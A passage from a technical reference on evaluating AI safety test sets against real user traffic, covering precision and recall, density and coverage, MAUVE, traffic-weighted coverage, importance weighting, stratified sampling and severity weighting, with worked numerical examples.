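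These examples are better evidence for a company's private use of Clio than for the summaries it publishes. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. An outsider working from a published list can't see the unfiltered results or trace them to accounts. Even with those protections off, one person getting dangerous help in a single chat would probably not stand out, because Clio is designed to find patterns across many conversations.

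## Precision and recall of a test set

With a published summary, testers can only compare categories. If they have logged prompts, from WildChat for instance, they can use them as a reference sample and compare the test set with it prompt by prompt. The usual measures are precision, the share of test prompts that resemble at least one reference prompt, and recall, the share of reference prompts that resemble at least one test prompt.

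Precision and recall both require a rule for deciding when two prompts resemble each other. The simplest rule is that two prompts match if their embeddings lie within a chosen distance, called the radius. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the same arithmetic works in one. Suppose five logged prompts have embeddings at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, four test prompts have embeddings at 2.5, 3.5, 20 and 21, and the radius is 1.

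The test prompts at 2.5 and 3.5 each have a logged prompt within 1, but those at 20 and 21 don't, so precision is 2 out of 4, or 50%. The logged prompts at 2, 3 and 4 each have a test prompt within 1. Those at 1 and 10 don't, because their nearest test prompts are 1.5 and 6.5 away, so recall is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

### Why one number can't replace them

A test set with low recall needs new prompts, while one with low precision contains prompts that don't look like traffic, which the tester may want to rewrite, or keep if they are deliberate attacks. An average of precision and recall doesn't show which problem the set has, because 90% precision with 30% recall gives the same average as 30% precision with 90% recall. In the pharmacy example, the tester who copied 1,000 messages about prescription status from the log had perfect precision and very low recall.

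Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, used news articles to demonstrate the problem. They compared a reference set of world news and sport articles with two other sets. One contained only world news, so it missed half the reference. The other was split evenly between world news, sport, business and science, so half of it was off-topic. MAUVE, the score that Seegmiller and Preum used on WildChat, was almost identical for the two sets, while precision and recall distinguished them.

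### A curve instead of two numbers

Researchers developed these measures for generative models, which produce images or text meant to look like real examples. An evaluator can apply them to a test set by treating it as the generated samples and a traffic log as the real ones.

Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, gave the original definition for two distributions. In terms of test sets, Q has precision $\alpha$ at recall $\beta$ with respect to P if some shared mix of inputs $\mu$ satisfies

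$$P=\beta\mu+(1-\beta)\nu_P,\qquad Q=\alpha\mu+(1-\alpha)\nu_Q.$$

Here $\nu_P$ is the traffic that the test set misses, and $\nu_Q$ is the part of the test set that the traffic lacks. Different choices of $\mu$ give different pairs of values, so the result is a curve. When the inputs fall into cells $c$, each positive number $\lambda$ gives one point on it:

$$\alpha(\lambda)=\sum_c \min\big(\lambda P(c),\,Q(c)\big),\qquad \beta(\lambda)=\frac{\alpha(\lambda)}{\lambda}.$$

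For the invented assistant from the start of this reference, whose traffic was mostly coding and writing but whose test set was mostly harmful requests, three points on the curve are:

| λ | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 8% |
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 85% |

The top row means that 8% of the traffic could be selected to match the test set's mix exactly. The middle row is the overlap between the test set's shares and the traffic's shares. The bottom row means that about 21% of the test set, or 212 prompts, could match the mix of all the traffic except the health questions, which no test prompt covers.

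Prompts don't come sorted into cells, so Sajjadi and colleagues pooled both samples, grouped their embeddings into 20 clusters with k-means and compared how many points from each sample fell into each cluster. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (Simon, Webster and Rabin, 2019) extended the definition beyond finite lists of cells and connected the curve to classifiers that tell two samples apart.

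### The nearest-neighbour version

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, objected that a curve leaves the user to decide which point matters. They also found that the clustering method misjudged samples packed closely together. In their image tests, it gave the lowest precision to a set of realistic but very similar faces. Five hundred prompts built from one jailbreak template would also be packed closely together.

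Their method has no clusters. It also has no fixed radius, which would be too large where prompts are crowded and too small where they are sparse. Applied to prompts, it works as follows:

1. Take equal numbers of logged prompts and test prompts, and convert them all to embeddings.
2. Around each logged prompt, draw a sphere that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other logged prompts.
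3. Count the share of test prompts that fall inside at least one of these spheres. This is the precision.
4. Draw spheres around the test prompts in the same way, using their distances to each other, and count the share of logged prompts that fall inside at least one. This is the recall.

Write $r_1,\dots,r_N$ for the logged prompts' embeddings and $t_1,\dots,t_M$ for the test prompts'. Let $\rho_k(\cdot)$ be the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in its own set. The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

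$$\text{precision}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\big[\|t_j-r_i\|\le\rho_k(r_i)\text{ for some }i\big],$$

$$\text{recall}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\|r_i-t_j\|\le\rho_k(t_j)\text{ for some }j\big].$$

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used $k=3$ and 50,000 images from each set. *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) still uses the method, applying it to simulated gene activity.

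On the number line with $k=1$, the logged prompts at 1, 2, 3 and 4 each get a radius of 1, and so do all four test prompts. Precision and recall are still 50% and 60%. But the isolated logged prompt at 10 gets a radius of 6, because its nearest neighbour is at 4, so its sphere covers everything from 4 to 16. A test prompt at 15 would therefore count as realistic, although it is five units from the nearest logged prompt.

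Kynkäänniemi and colleagues argued that these oversized spheres hardly affect the results for a large set of generated images, because few images land in such sparse regions, but that they can make the rating of a single image badly wrong. To rate single images, they discarded the larger half of the spheres, divided each remaining sphere's radius by the image's distance from its centre, and took the highest result. A result of 1 or more means the image is inside at least one of those spheres. The prompt at 15 scores 1.2 (a radius of 6 divided by a distance of 5) if the sphere around 10 is kept, and 0.09 if it is discarded.

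Their argument is less reassuring for prompts, because test prompts may well land in the sparse regions more often than generated faces do. Chat logs contain many odd prompts, such as pasted error messages, that are far from all the others, and attackers write unusual prompts on purpose.

### Density and coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed replacements for both measures. Density replaces precision. It counts how many of the logged prompts' spheres contain each test prompt, instead of only checking whether one does:

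$$\text{density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\|t_j-r_i\|\le\rho_k(r_i)\big].$$

Coverage, which here means one specific formula, replaces recall. It is the share of logged prompts whose own sphere contains at least one test prompt:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\|t_j-r_i\|\le\rho_k(r_i)\text{ for some }j\big].$$

Both formulas use only the spheres around the real samples. The table gives all four measures for several test sets on the number line, with the same logged prompts and $k=1$.

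| Test prompts at | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 3.5, 20, 21 | 50% | 60% | 1.0 | 60% |
| 2.5, 3.5, 15, 20, 21 | 60% | 80% | 1.0 | 80% |
| 2.5, 3.5, 20 | 67% | 80% | 1.33 | 60% |
| 1, 10 | 100% | 100% | 1.5 | 60% |

Adding the prompt at 15 raises precision, as expected. It also raises recall, because its nearest neighbour among the test prompts is at 20, so its sphere has radius 5 and just reaches the logged prompt at 10. Density stays at 1.0, since the prompt at 15 lies in one sphere while those at 2.5 and 3.5 lie in two each. But coverage rises misleadingly, because the sphere of radius 6 now contains a test prompt.

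In the third row, deleting the test prompt at 21 raises recall from 60% to 80%. Without that neighbour, the test prompt at 20 has a larger sphere, which now includes the logged prompts at 4 and 10. Coverage doesn't change, because it doesn't use spheres around test prompts.

The last row follows a construction in *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020). A test set of only the two real prompts that are farthest apart has perfect precision, because both are real. With $k=1$ it very probably has perfect recall too, because the two spheres are so large that together they cover everything. Its coverage is 60%, which is still too high for two prompts.

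Density can exceed 1 because it is not a share. It averages 1 when the two sets come from the same distribution, but it is also 1.0 in the first row, where half the test prompts are far from any traffic. The prompts in the crowded region score high enough to offset the rest.

Naeem and colleagues found weaknesses in the older measures on larger samples too. When they drew the "real" and "generated" samples from the same 64-dimensional distribution, precision was only 0.68 and recall 0.67, while density was 1.06 and coverage 0.97. A tester who measures 68% precision therefore can't conclude that 32% of the prompts are unrealistic. Splitting the log into random halves and scoring one half against the other gives a better baseline than 100%.

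They also tested lopsided sets by starting from data with ten equal groups and shifting more and more of the generated sample into one group. Recall did not change until about 90% of the sample was in that group, while coverage fell gradually. A test set with 90% of its prompts on one topic and a few on each of the others could have similarly high recall. Recall measures how widely a set spreads, so judging whether common requests get enough prompts also requires knowing each topic's share of traffic.

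Coverage may help less with prompts than it did with images. Naeem and colleagues drew the spheres around real samples because real images have fewer outliers than generated ones. With prompts, the log plausibly has more outliers than the test set, because the log is messy and the test set is curated. The second row of the table shows what can go wrong in that case.

### MAUVE

In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) built a score for comparing machine-written text with human text. They began by distinguishing two errors a model can make. It may produce text that people wouldn't write, which is low precision, or fail to produce text that they would, which is low recall.

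The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard way to measure such errors. For cells,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}.$$

It is infinite if any cell has traffic but no test prompts, as health questions do for the invented assistant. One empty cell would make every other difference irrelevant. Pillutla and colleagues avoid this by comparing each distribution with a blend of the two, $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. As $\lambda$ varies, the points

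$$\Big(e^{-c_0\,\mathrm{KL}(Q|R_\lambda)},\;e^{-c_0\,\mathrm{KL}(P|R_\lambda)}\Big)$$

trace a curve, with a positive constant $c_0$ setting the scale. MAUVE is the area under the curve, with clusters of embeddings serving as the cells.

The area doesn't show which error is larger. Le Bronnec and colleagues found the same problem with real models as with the news articles. When language models continued passages of web text, chat models had higher precision and lower recall than the versions without chat training, yet their MAUVE scores were similar. Test prompts written by a chat model might likewise look realistic but lack variety, although that experiment didn't involve prompts. MAUVE is more useful for detecting that two sets of prompts differ than for deciding what to add or remove.

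### What researchers have validated

The evidence for these measures comes mostly from other kinds of data.

| Measure | Material used to test it |
|---|---|
| Precision–recall curves (Sajjadi and colleagues) | Images, plus one small experiment on sentences |
| Nearest-neighbour precision and recall (Kynkäänniemi and colleagues) | Images and synthetic points |
| Density and coverage (Naeem and colleagues) | Images, synthetic points and recordings of spoken digits |
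| MAUVE (Pillutla and colleagues) | Machine-written continuations of web text, news and stories |
| Nearest-neighbour precision and recall for text (Le Bronnec and colleagues) | News articles and model-written English text |

Sajjadi and colleagues removed topics from a collection of sentences, and recall fell as it should. Le Bronnec and colleagues compared their scores with quality and diversity ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo, not from people. Pillutla and colleagues did compare MAUVE with human judgments, but those judgments were of generated text.

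None of these experiments shows that the measures work for test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum applied MAUVE to user prompts, but the MAUVE score poorly predicted how much a shift reduced their models' performance. Testers should therefore check how these measures behave on difficult cases before using them on prompts.

### Cases that can mislead the measures

Precision and recall depend on how much the embedding responds to wording as well as meaning. Suppose a user types "why wont my loop stop" and a benchmark contains "Identify the error that prevents the following loop from terminating." An embedding that mainly reflects meaning will put these close together, so precision can be high even if no user writes like the benchmark. An embedding that is sensitive to wording will separate them, so recall may be low even though the test covers the right task. The better choice depends on whether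 the model's failures vary with style. The success of past-tense jailbreaks, which reword a harmful request in the past tense, suggests that they sometimes do. A tester can rewrite a few hundred logged prompts in formal English, then measure the precision of the originals and the rewrites against the rest of the log. If the two figures are about equal, the measure isn't detecting style.

Harmless and harmful requests can use nearly the same words. "How do I open my locked car without a key?" and "How do I open someone's locked car without a key?" differ by one word. If only the first is in the log, the second can still count as realistic. If only the first is in the test set, harmful requests in the log can count as covered. Labelling prompts as harmful or harmless first, then computing the measures separately for each label, prevents these false matches. Le Bronnec and colleagues recommend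 separate scores for different groups in the data, though their aim was to detect bias. However, an ordinary log may contain few harmful requests, so their spheres would be few and large.

Most test prompts are single messages, while a logged conversation may have 40. Embedding the whole conversation mixes its topics. Embedding only the opening message misses a harmful request that comes after a friendly start, and embedding only the last message may capture only "yes, do that". The embedding model also has a length limit. GPT-2, which Pillutla and colleagues and Le Bronnec and colleagues both used, accepts at most 1,024 tokens, about half the length of the average user message in the enlarged WildChat. At a minimum, a comparison should embed the same unit of text from the test set and the traffic.

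**Unequal sample sizes.** Suppose a test set of $M$ prompts comes from exactly the same distribution as a log of $N$ prompts. Naeem and colleagues proved that its coverage will on average be

$$1-\frac{(N-1)(N-2)\cdots(N-k)}{(M+N-1)(M+N-2)\cdots(M+N-k)}.$$

With $k=5$ and 1,000 prompts on each side, a test set that matches the traffic perfectly has an expected score of 96.9%. With 100,000 logged prompts and 1,000 test prompts, its expected score is only 4.9%, because the larger log has much smaller spheres and most contain no test prompt. Drawing 1,000 prompts from the log solves this problem but loses rare uses. A use that makes up one in 10,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of appearing in such a sample.

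Small samples make precision and recall unreliable even when both samples are the same size. In Le Bronnec and colleagues' tests, the two scores kept changing until each sample had about 3,000 texts, and they settled on 4,000. Many evaluation sets are smaller than that. Drawing a new sample of reference texts also changed precision more than drawing a new sample of the model's texts did, so anyone comparing two test sets should score both against the same reference sample.

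**The choice of k.** A larger $k$ widens every sphere and pushes precision, recall and coverage towards 100%. On the number line, going from $k=1$ to $k=2$ raises both recall and coverage from 60% to 100%. The effect is smaller in large samples, but it still occurs. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used 3, Le Bronnec and colleagues 4, and Naeem and colleagues 5. With their formula for coverage, a tester can pick $k$ so that a perfect match would score above 95%. Precision and recall have no such formula, so it is better to report them for several values of $k$.

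**The choice of embedding.** Le Bronnec and colleagues scored generated biographies with six embedding models. Precision scores from GPT-2 Large correlated at 0.99 with those from a bigger GPT-2, but at 0.70 with those from BART, a different kind of language model. The lowest correlation for recall was 0.67. These correlations suggest that different embeddings would often rank the same texts similarly, but they don't show that the percentages would match.

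An unsuitable embedding can distort the scores much more. Naeem and colleagues compared real and generated recordings of spoken digits. With an embedding network trained on photographs, coverage was 0.02, even though the generated recordings included a variety of digits. With an untrained network, it was 0.65. A log full of code, or of languages that the embedding model represents poorly, could cause a similar problem.

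### Scoring prompts by likelihood

Precision compares each test prompt with individual logged prompts. A language model trained on user prompts offers another way to judge realism, and Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, use one for a score they call fidelity. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on English prompts from ShareGPT, a dataset of user conversations, and then measured perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. For $n$ safety policies,

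$$\text{fidelity}=\frac1n\sum_{p=1}^{n}\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{users}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_p},$$

where $\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{users}}$ is the perplexity of the real prompts and $\mathrm{PPL}_p$ is that of the attack prompts written for policy $p$. If real prompts have a perplexity of 40 and the attack prompts for one policy have 80, that policy contributes 0.5.

The score is good at penalising gibberish, which some automated attacks produce and ordinary users rarely type. It is closer to precision than to recall, because it doesn't measure whether kinds of request are missing. A thousand copies of one very predictable prompt could score above 1. Pillutla and colleagues made a related criticism of comparing texts by their perplexity under an outside model, because a single number can't show the balance between unrealistic text and missing variety.

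High fidelity also doesn't show that users make such requests, because an attack phrased in everyday English can score well even if nobody has sent anything like it. Hu and colleagues suggest prioritizing fidelity when estimating realistic violation rates for a product with live traffic, but that estimate would also require knowing how often each kind of harmful request occurs.

### Finding test items for a particular use

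Low recall shows that some traffic has no matching test prompt. The missing prompts may already exist in another benchmark, and *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool to search for them. A user describes a use case, such as "organic chemistry", and the tool searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites. In its best version, GPT-5 mini first writes three sample test questions for the use case in different formats. The tool then retrieves the benchmark items whose embeddings are closest to the samples, and a language model removes the clearly off-topic ones.

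Diddee and colleagues also report "precision", but theirs is the share of retrieved items that are relevant to the query. A language model judged relevance and counted partly relevant items as successes. For the first 20 results, the scores were:

| Type of query | BenchBrowser | Random items |
|---|---|---|
| Broad topics, such as law | 89% | 30% |
| Skills, such as creative writing | 84% | 31% |
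| Applications, such as tips for winter gardening | 56% | 5% |

The 30% score for random items suggests that the judge was lenient about broad topics. The application queries are closest to what users ask for. Diddee and colleagues derived them from Clio's published clusters and suspect that they scored lower because there are too few relevant benchmark items. The retrieval method may also have contributed, and the score alone can't separate the two causes.

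Changing one detail of a query can reveal a gap. When Diddee and colleagues replaced "programming in Python" with "programming in Go", the number of available items dropped sharply, so a benchmark score for "programming" may mostly reflect Python. An empty result is weaker evidence than a full one because the search tool can miss items that exist. On broad topics with known relevant items, its recall in the first 20 results was 42%, partly because a result from an overlapping topic counted as a miss, such as a college chemistry item returned for school chemistry.

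## Weighting coverage by how often each kind of request occurs

A logged prompt counts towards recall if a single test prompt resembles it, but nobody can estimate a failure rate from one prompt. Weighted coverage sets a higher bar. It is the share of traffic in cells that have at least $m$ test prompts:

$$\text{weighted coverage}=\sum_c P(c)\,\mathbf 1[n_c\ge m].$$

Let $n_c$ be the number of test prompts in cell $c$, and $P(c)$ the cell's share of traffic, taken from a log or a published summary. Plain coverage is the share of cells with at least $m$ prompts, regardless of how much traffic each cell gets.

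The developer of the invented assistant tested four of its five cells. With $m=50$, plain coverage is 80% and weighted coverage is 85%, because the untested cell, health questions, holds 15% of traffic. With $m=150$, coding and writing no longer count as covered, since they have only 100 prompts each, so plain coverage falls to 40% and weighted coverage to 15%. A coverage score therefore means little without its $m$, which should depend on how precisely the tester needs to know each cell's failure rate. For example, one failure in 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

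The two measures can be much further apart on real data. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (*Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, 2026) searched about 4.5 million public conversations for requests matching the 2,087 work activities in O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. They found at least 50 usable queries for 143 activities, or 6.9% of the list. Anthropic's published usage data doesn't include every activity. The 143 make up 12.5% of the activities that appear there but account for 31.3% of the usage that could be matched to O\*NET.

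Even so, the set lacks the two most common activities in Claude's traffic, "Modify software programs to improve performance" and "Tutor students who need extra assistance". But it includes the related activities "Write computer programming code" and "Develop instructional materials", so the missing traffic may be more similar to the test set than one would expect from the 31.3% figure.

### From test results to a deployment rate

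Suppose the invented assistant gives 73 bad replies to its 1,000 test prompts. Multiplying each cell's failure rate by its share of traffic gives its contribution to the deployment rate:

| Cell | Share of traffic | Test prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.4 |
| Writing | 30% | 100 | 2 | 2% | 0.6 |
| Health questions | 15% | 0 | – | unknown | 0 to 15 |
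| Role-play | 10% | 200 | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Harmful requests | 5% | 600 | 60 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 73 | 7.3% (raw) | 2.0 to 17.0 |

The raw failure rate of 7.3% is too high for traffic in the four tested cells because harmful requests, where the assistant does worst, make up 60% of the test but only 5% of traffic. The four cells hold 85% of traffic and contribute 2.0 percentage points to the deployment failure rate, so the failure rate within covered traffic is 2.0 divided by 0.85, or 2.35%.

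The assistant could fail on none of the health questions or all of them, so the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2.0% to 17.0%, ignoring sampling error in the other cells. The range is 15 points wide because 15% of traffic is untested. A developer who thinks the assistant can't fail on more than a tenth of health questions could narrow the range to 2.0–3.5%, but that would rest on the developer's opinion, not a test result.

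The traffic shares are estimates too, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with several plausible sets of shares. If harmful requests were really 10% of traffic and coding 35%, for example, the tested cells would contribute 2.45 points instead of 2.0. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) varies the weights in a score that combines four benchmarks. Its main weights, from 40% for grade-school mathematics down to 10% for truthfulness, are illustrative, so it also reports results with equal weights and other mixes.

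Weights can also affect which model looks best. In Wan and colleagues' tests, the open model gpt-oss-120b tied for first on 500 randomly chosen public queries but had a clear lead across the 143 work activities. The weighting may not be the only cause, because the researchers also removed low-quality and non-work queries from the work-activity set.

### Importance weights

The same correction works one prompt at a time. Wherever $Q(x)$ is above zero, $P(x)$ equals $Q(x)$ multiplied by $P(x)/Q(x)$, so

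$$F_P=\sum_x P(x)f(x)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x).$$

The ratio $w(x)=P(x)/Q(x)$ is the importance weight. The deployment rate is therefore the test average after each result has been multiplied by its weight, provided that the test distribution includes everything in the traffic. With $N$ test prompts, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if reply $i$ is bad and 0 otherwise, there are two common estimates:

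$$\hat F=\frac1N\sum_i w_i y_i,\qquad \tilde F=\frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

In the example, each coding prompt has a weight of 4 (40% divided by 10%), each writing prompt 3, each role-play prompt 0.5 and each harmful prompt about 0.083. The weighted failures add up to 20. Dividing by the 1,000 prompts gives 2.0%, and dividing by the sum of the weights, 850, gives 2.35%. The correct failure rate for covered traffic is 2.35%. Anyone who presents it as the rate for all traffic is assuming that health questions have the same failure rate as covered traffic.

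Analysts can also estimate weights without cells. One method trains a classifier to tell logged prompts from test prompts. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a test prompt an 80% chance of coming from the log, that prompt's weight is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) instead fits a statistical model to the embeddings of each set of prompts. It uses the resulting weights to predict a language model's score on a new coding benchmark from its results on an old one.

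Uneven weights make an estimate noisier, because a few results count for a lot. One more failure in coding would raise the example's estimate by 0.4 percentage points, while one more among the harmful requests would raise it by about 0.008. The usual summary of this loss is the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{850^2}{2{,}554}\approx 283.$$

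So the 1,000 prompts give roughly the precision of 283 drawn at random from the covered traffic.

That figure is only a rule of thumb. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) found that its derivation relies on a series of doubtful approximations. The flaw they consider worst is that the result can never exceed the number of prompts, although a well-chosen test distribution can give a more precise estimate than as many random draws from the traffic. The formula also uses only the weights and ignores what the analyst is measuring, so it gives 283 for the example whichever replies fail. With the failures in the table, the true figure is roughly 450, because replies with large weights rarely fail. It would be about 220 if the only failures were ten coding replies. The formula would also give 1,000 for a thousand copies of one prompt with equal weights.

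Kaur uses the term "effective sample size" for a different problem. Prompts written from the same template tend to fail together. If the 600 harmful prompts came from 60 templates with ten variations each, and the correlation within a template were 0.1, they would give about as much information as 316 independent prompts. A test set can have both problems.

### When the weights fail

Weighting can't correct for an empty cell, because there are no results to weight. The effective sample size of 283 doesn't reflect empty cells, because it is calculated only from prompts in the test set.

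Nearly empty cells cause extreme weights. Suppose the developer swaps one harmful prompt for one health question. That question gets a weight of 150, so the estimate is 17.0% if the reply is bad and 2.0% if it is good. The effective sample size falls to about 40. Weighted coverage with $m=50$ stays at 85%, which is a good reason to require more than one prompt per cell. Capping the weights would narrow the gap between those two estimates but introduce bias.

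The number of prompts needed grows quickly as the traffic differs more from the test set. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, under fairly general conditions, the required sample is approximately $e^{\mathrm{KL}(P|Q)}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the four tested cells the divergence is about 1, so weighting requires few prompts. A divergence of 10 would require about 22,000 prompts, and a divergence of 20 nearly 500 million. Whole prompts differ in language, length and style as well as topic, so weights based on the full text could easily require too many prompts to be practical.

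Grouping prompts into cells avoids many extreme weights, but it assumes that the test prompts in each cell are typical of that cell's traffic. The invented assistant failed on 1% of the coding prompts. If those prompts were short textbook exercises, and the assistant fails on 5% of the long, messy files that users paste in, coding contributes 2.0 points rather than 0.4. The estimate can also be too high. If the harmful test prompts were elaborate jailbreaks, and users mostly make blunt requests on which the assistant fails 1% of the time, harmful requests contribute 0.05 points rather than 0.5.

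*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examines this trade-off for text and image classifiers. Users of its method write simple rules that sort inputs by properties likely to differ in deployment, such as whether a sentence contains "not", and the method computes weights from those properties alone. This avoids weighting for irrelevant differences, but the result will be biased if the rules omit a property that affects failures and differs in deployment. The method's errors were up to three times smaller than those of standard weighting when the rules captured the whole shift, and up to two times smaller when they didn't. Chatbot replies are harder to grade than classifications, so those gains may not carry over.

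### Finer and coarser cells

Anyone can raise a coverage score by merging cells. Here are the same 1,000 test results under five divisions of the traffic, with $m=50$:

| Division | Plain coverage | Weighted coverage | Estimated deployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell for everything | 100% | 100% | 7.3% |
| Harmful requests and everything else | 100% | 100% | 3.6% |
| The original cells, with writing and health merged | 100% | 100% | 2.3% |
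| The five original cells | 80% | 85% | 2.0–17.0% |
| Coding split in two, with one part untested | 67% | 75% | 1.9–26.9% |

In the last row, "explain code" makes up 30% of traffic and has all the coding prompts, while "fix code" makes up 10% and has none. Merging writing with health removes the uncertainty about health questions only by assuming that health questions fail as often as writing requests.

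Two papers give different coverage figures for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, which Wan and colleagues put at under 5% of the occupations in O\*NET. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) report in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* that it covers 47.8% of work domains. That figure matches 11 of O\*NET's 23 job families, and one task is enough to cover a family.

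Very fine cells also require many prompts and make sorting less reliable. A thousand clusters with 50 prompts each would take 50,000 prompts. Wan and colleagues tried O\*NET's 18,796 individual tasks before settling on work activities. At the finer level, their classifier made more mistakes and many tasks had too few conversations. A reasonable policy is to split a cell when there is reason to think its parts fail at different rates, and to report coverage at two or three levels of detail.

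### Choosing how many prompts each cell gets

A developer who hasn't yet built the test set can avoid most of this reweighting through stratified sampling, which means fixing the number of prompts for each cell in advance and drawing them at random from that cell's traffic. The simplest plan matches the traffic shares. Neyman allocation, a standard alternative, also gives more prompts to cells with more variable results:

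$$n_c=N\,\frac{P(c)\,\sigma_c}{\sum_{c'}P(c')\,\sigma_{c'}},\qquad \sigma_c=\sqrt{f_c(1-f_c)},$$

where $f_c$ is the cell's failure rate. Suppose a small pilot suggests that 5% of replies to health questions are bad. The plans for 1,000 prompts are then:

| Cell | Existing test | In proportion to traffic | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 400 | 263 |
| Writing | 100 | 300 | 278 |
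| Health questions | 0 | 150 | 216 |
| Role-play | 200 | 100 | 144 |
| Harmful requests | 600 | 50 | 99 |

The standard error of the overall failure rate is 0.51 percentage points with proportional allocation and 0.48 with Neyman allocation, so most of the improvement comes from including health questions at all.

*ReLE* (2026), a system for evaluating Chinese language models, uses Neyman allocation to save computing time. It first runs 5% of the items in each category, then runs more items in categories where the model's results vary. It weights each category by its share of the benchmark, so a developer interested in deployment would have to substitute traffic shares. Cutting back on stable categories is also risky for safety tests, because 50 pilot replies with no failures give an estimated variance of zero even though the true failure rate could be nearly 6%. Requiring at least $m$ prompts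 per cell ensures that such cells are still sampled.

Stratifying helps precision most when cells differ greatly. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) explains that the variance of an average comes partly from variation within cells and partly from differences between them, and that stratified sampling removes the between-cell part. Pinterest used cheap labels from a language model to sample many more search queries in finer groups, and the smallest change its tests could detect shrank by an order of magnitude. The invented assistant would gain much less. Failures are uncommon in all four of its tested cells, so differences between the cells account for only about 2% of the variance.

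Some testers have to stratify after filtering their questions. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites benchmark questions in different personal styles and removes rewrites that changed the meaning. Because this could remove hard questions more often than easy ones, it groups the remaining questions by difficulty and gives each group its original share of the benchmark.

### Adding severity

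Traffic weights treat every failure alike. To estimate expected harm, a tester can multiply each cell's contribution by a severity score $s_c$:

$$H=\sum_c P(c)\,s_c\,f_c.$$

Suppose a bad reply to a harmful request is 20 times as serious as a coding mistake, a bad health answer is 10 times as serious, and the other cells have a severity of 1. Harmful requests then cause 87% of the expected harm in the tested cells, but only a quarter of the expected failures. Weighting coverage by traffic multiplied by severity lowers it from 85% to 55%, mostly because nobody tested the health questions.

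Accounting for severity also makes the developer's original test set look more sensible. Neyman allocation using these scores and only the four tested cells assigns about 740 of 1,000 prompts to harmful requests. The existing 600 harmful prompts are therefore fairly well suited to estimating how much harm bad replies do, although they are a poor choice for estimating how often replies are bad. The result depends heavily on the factor of 20, which is a judgement, so the unweighted failure rates should appear alongside it.

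Severity can also determine how much evidence a cell needs. Kaur defines a loss ratio $L$, the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. If the odds that the model is unsafe are $O_0$ before the test, a clean result justifies release only if it multiplies those odds by $1/(LO_0)$ or less. With even odds and a loss ratio of 100, a clean result must reduce the odds by a factor of at least 100. A cell where failures are catastrophic should therefore have a larger $m$ than one where they are annoying.

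### Traffic that the log missed

All of these calculations start from traffic shares, and a log has no examples of requests that users happened not to make while the company was recording. The Good–Turing estimate gives the total share of this missing traffic. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, traces it to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War. If $f_1$ is the number of cells that occur exactly once in $n$ logged messages, then

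$$\text{estimated share of unseen cells}=\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

A message chosen at random from the log is the only example of its kind with probability $f_1/n$. Removing such a message would leave no others of its kind in the log. The removed message stands in for the next one a user will send, so about $f_1/n$ of new messages should belong to kinds not yet in the log.

Suppose an analyst sorts 1,000 logged messages into several hundred fine clusters, and 40 of the messages are each the only message in their cluster. About 4% of traffic then belongs to clusters that don't appear in the log. A test set with enough prompts for every logged cluster would score 100% for weighted coverage, but its true coverage would be closer to 96%.

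The missing share is fairly predictable in a large random sample. According to a bound that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) takes from earlier work, the chance that it exceeds its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more in a sample of $n$ messages is at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$. With 10,000 messages, the chance that it is three or more percentage points above its expected value is less than 1 in 8,000.

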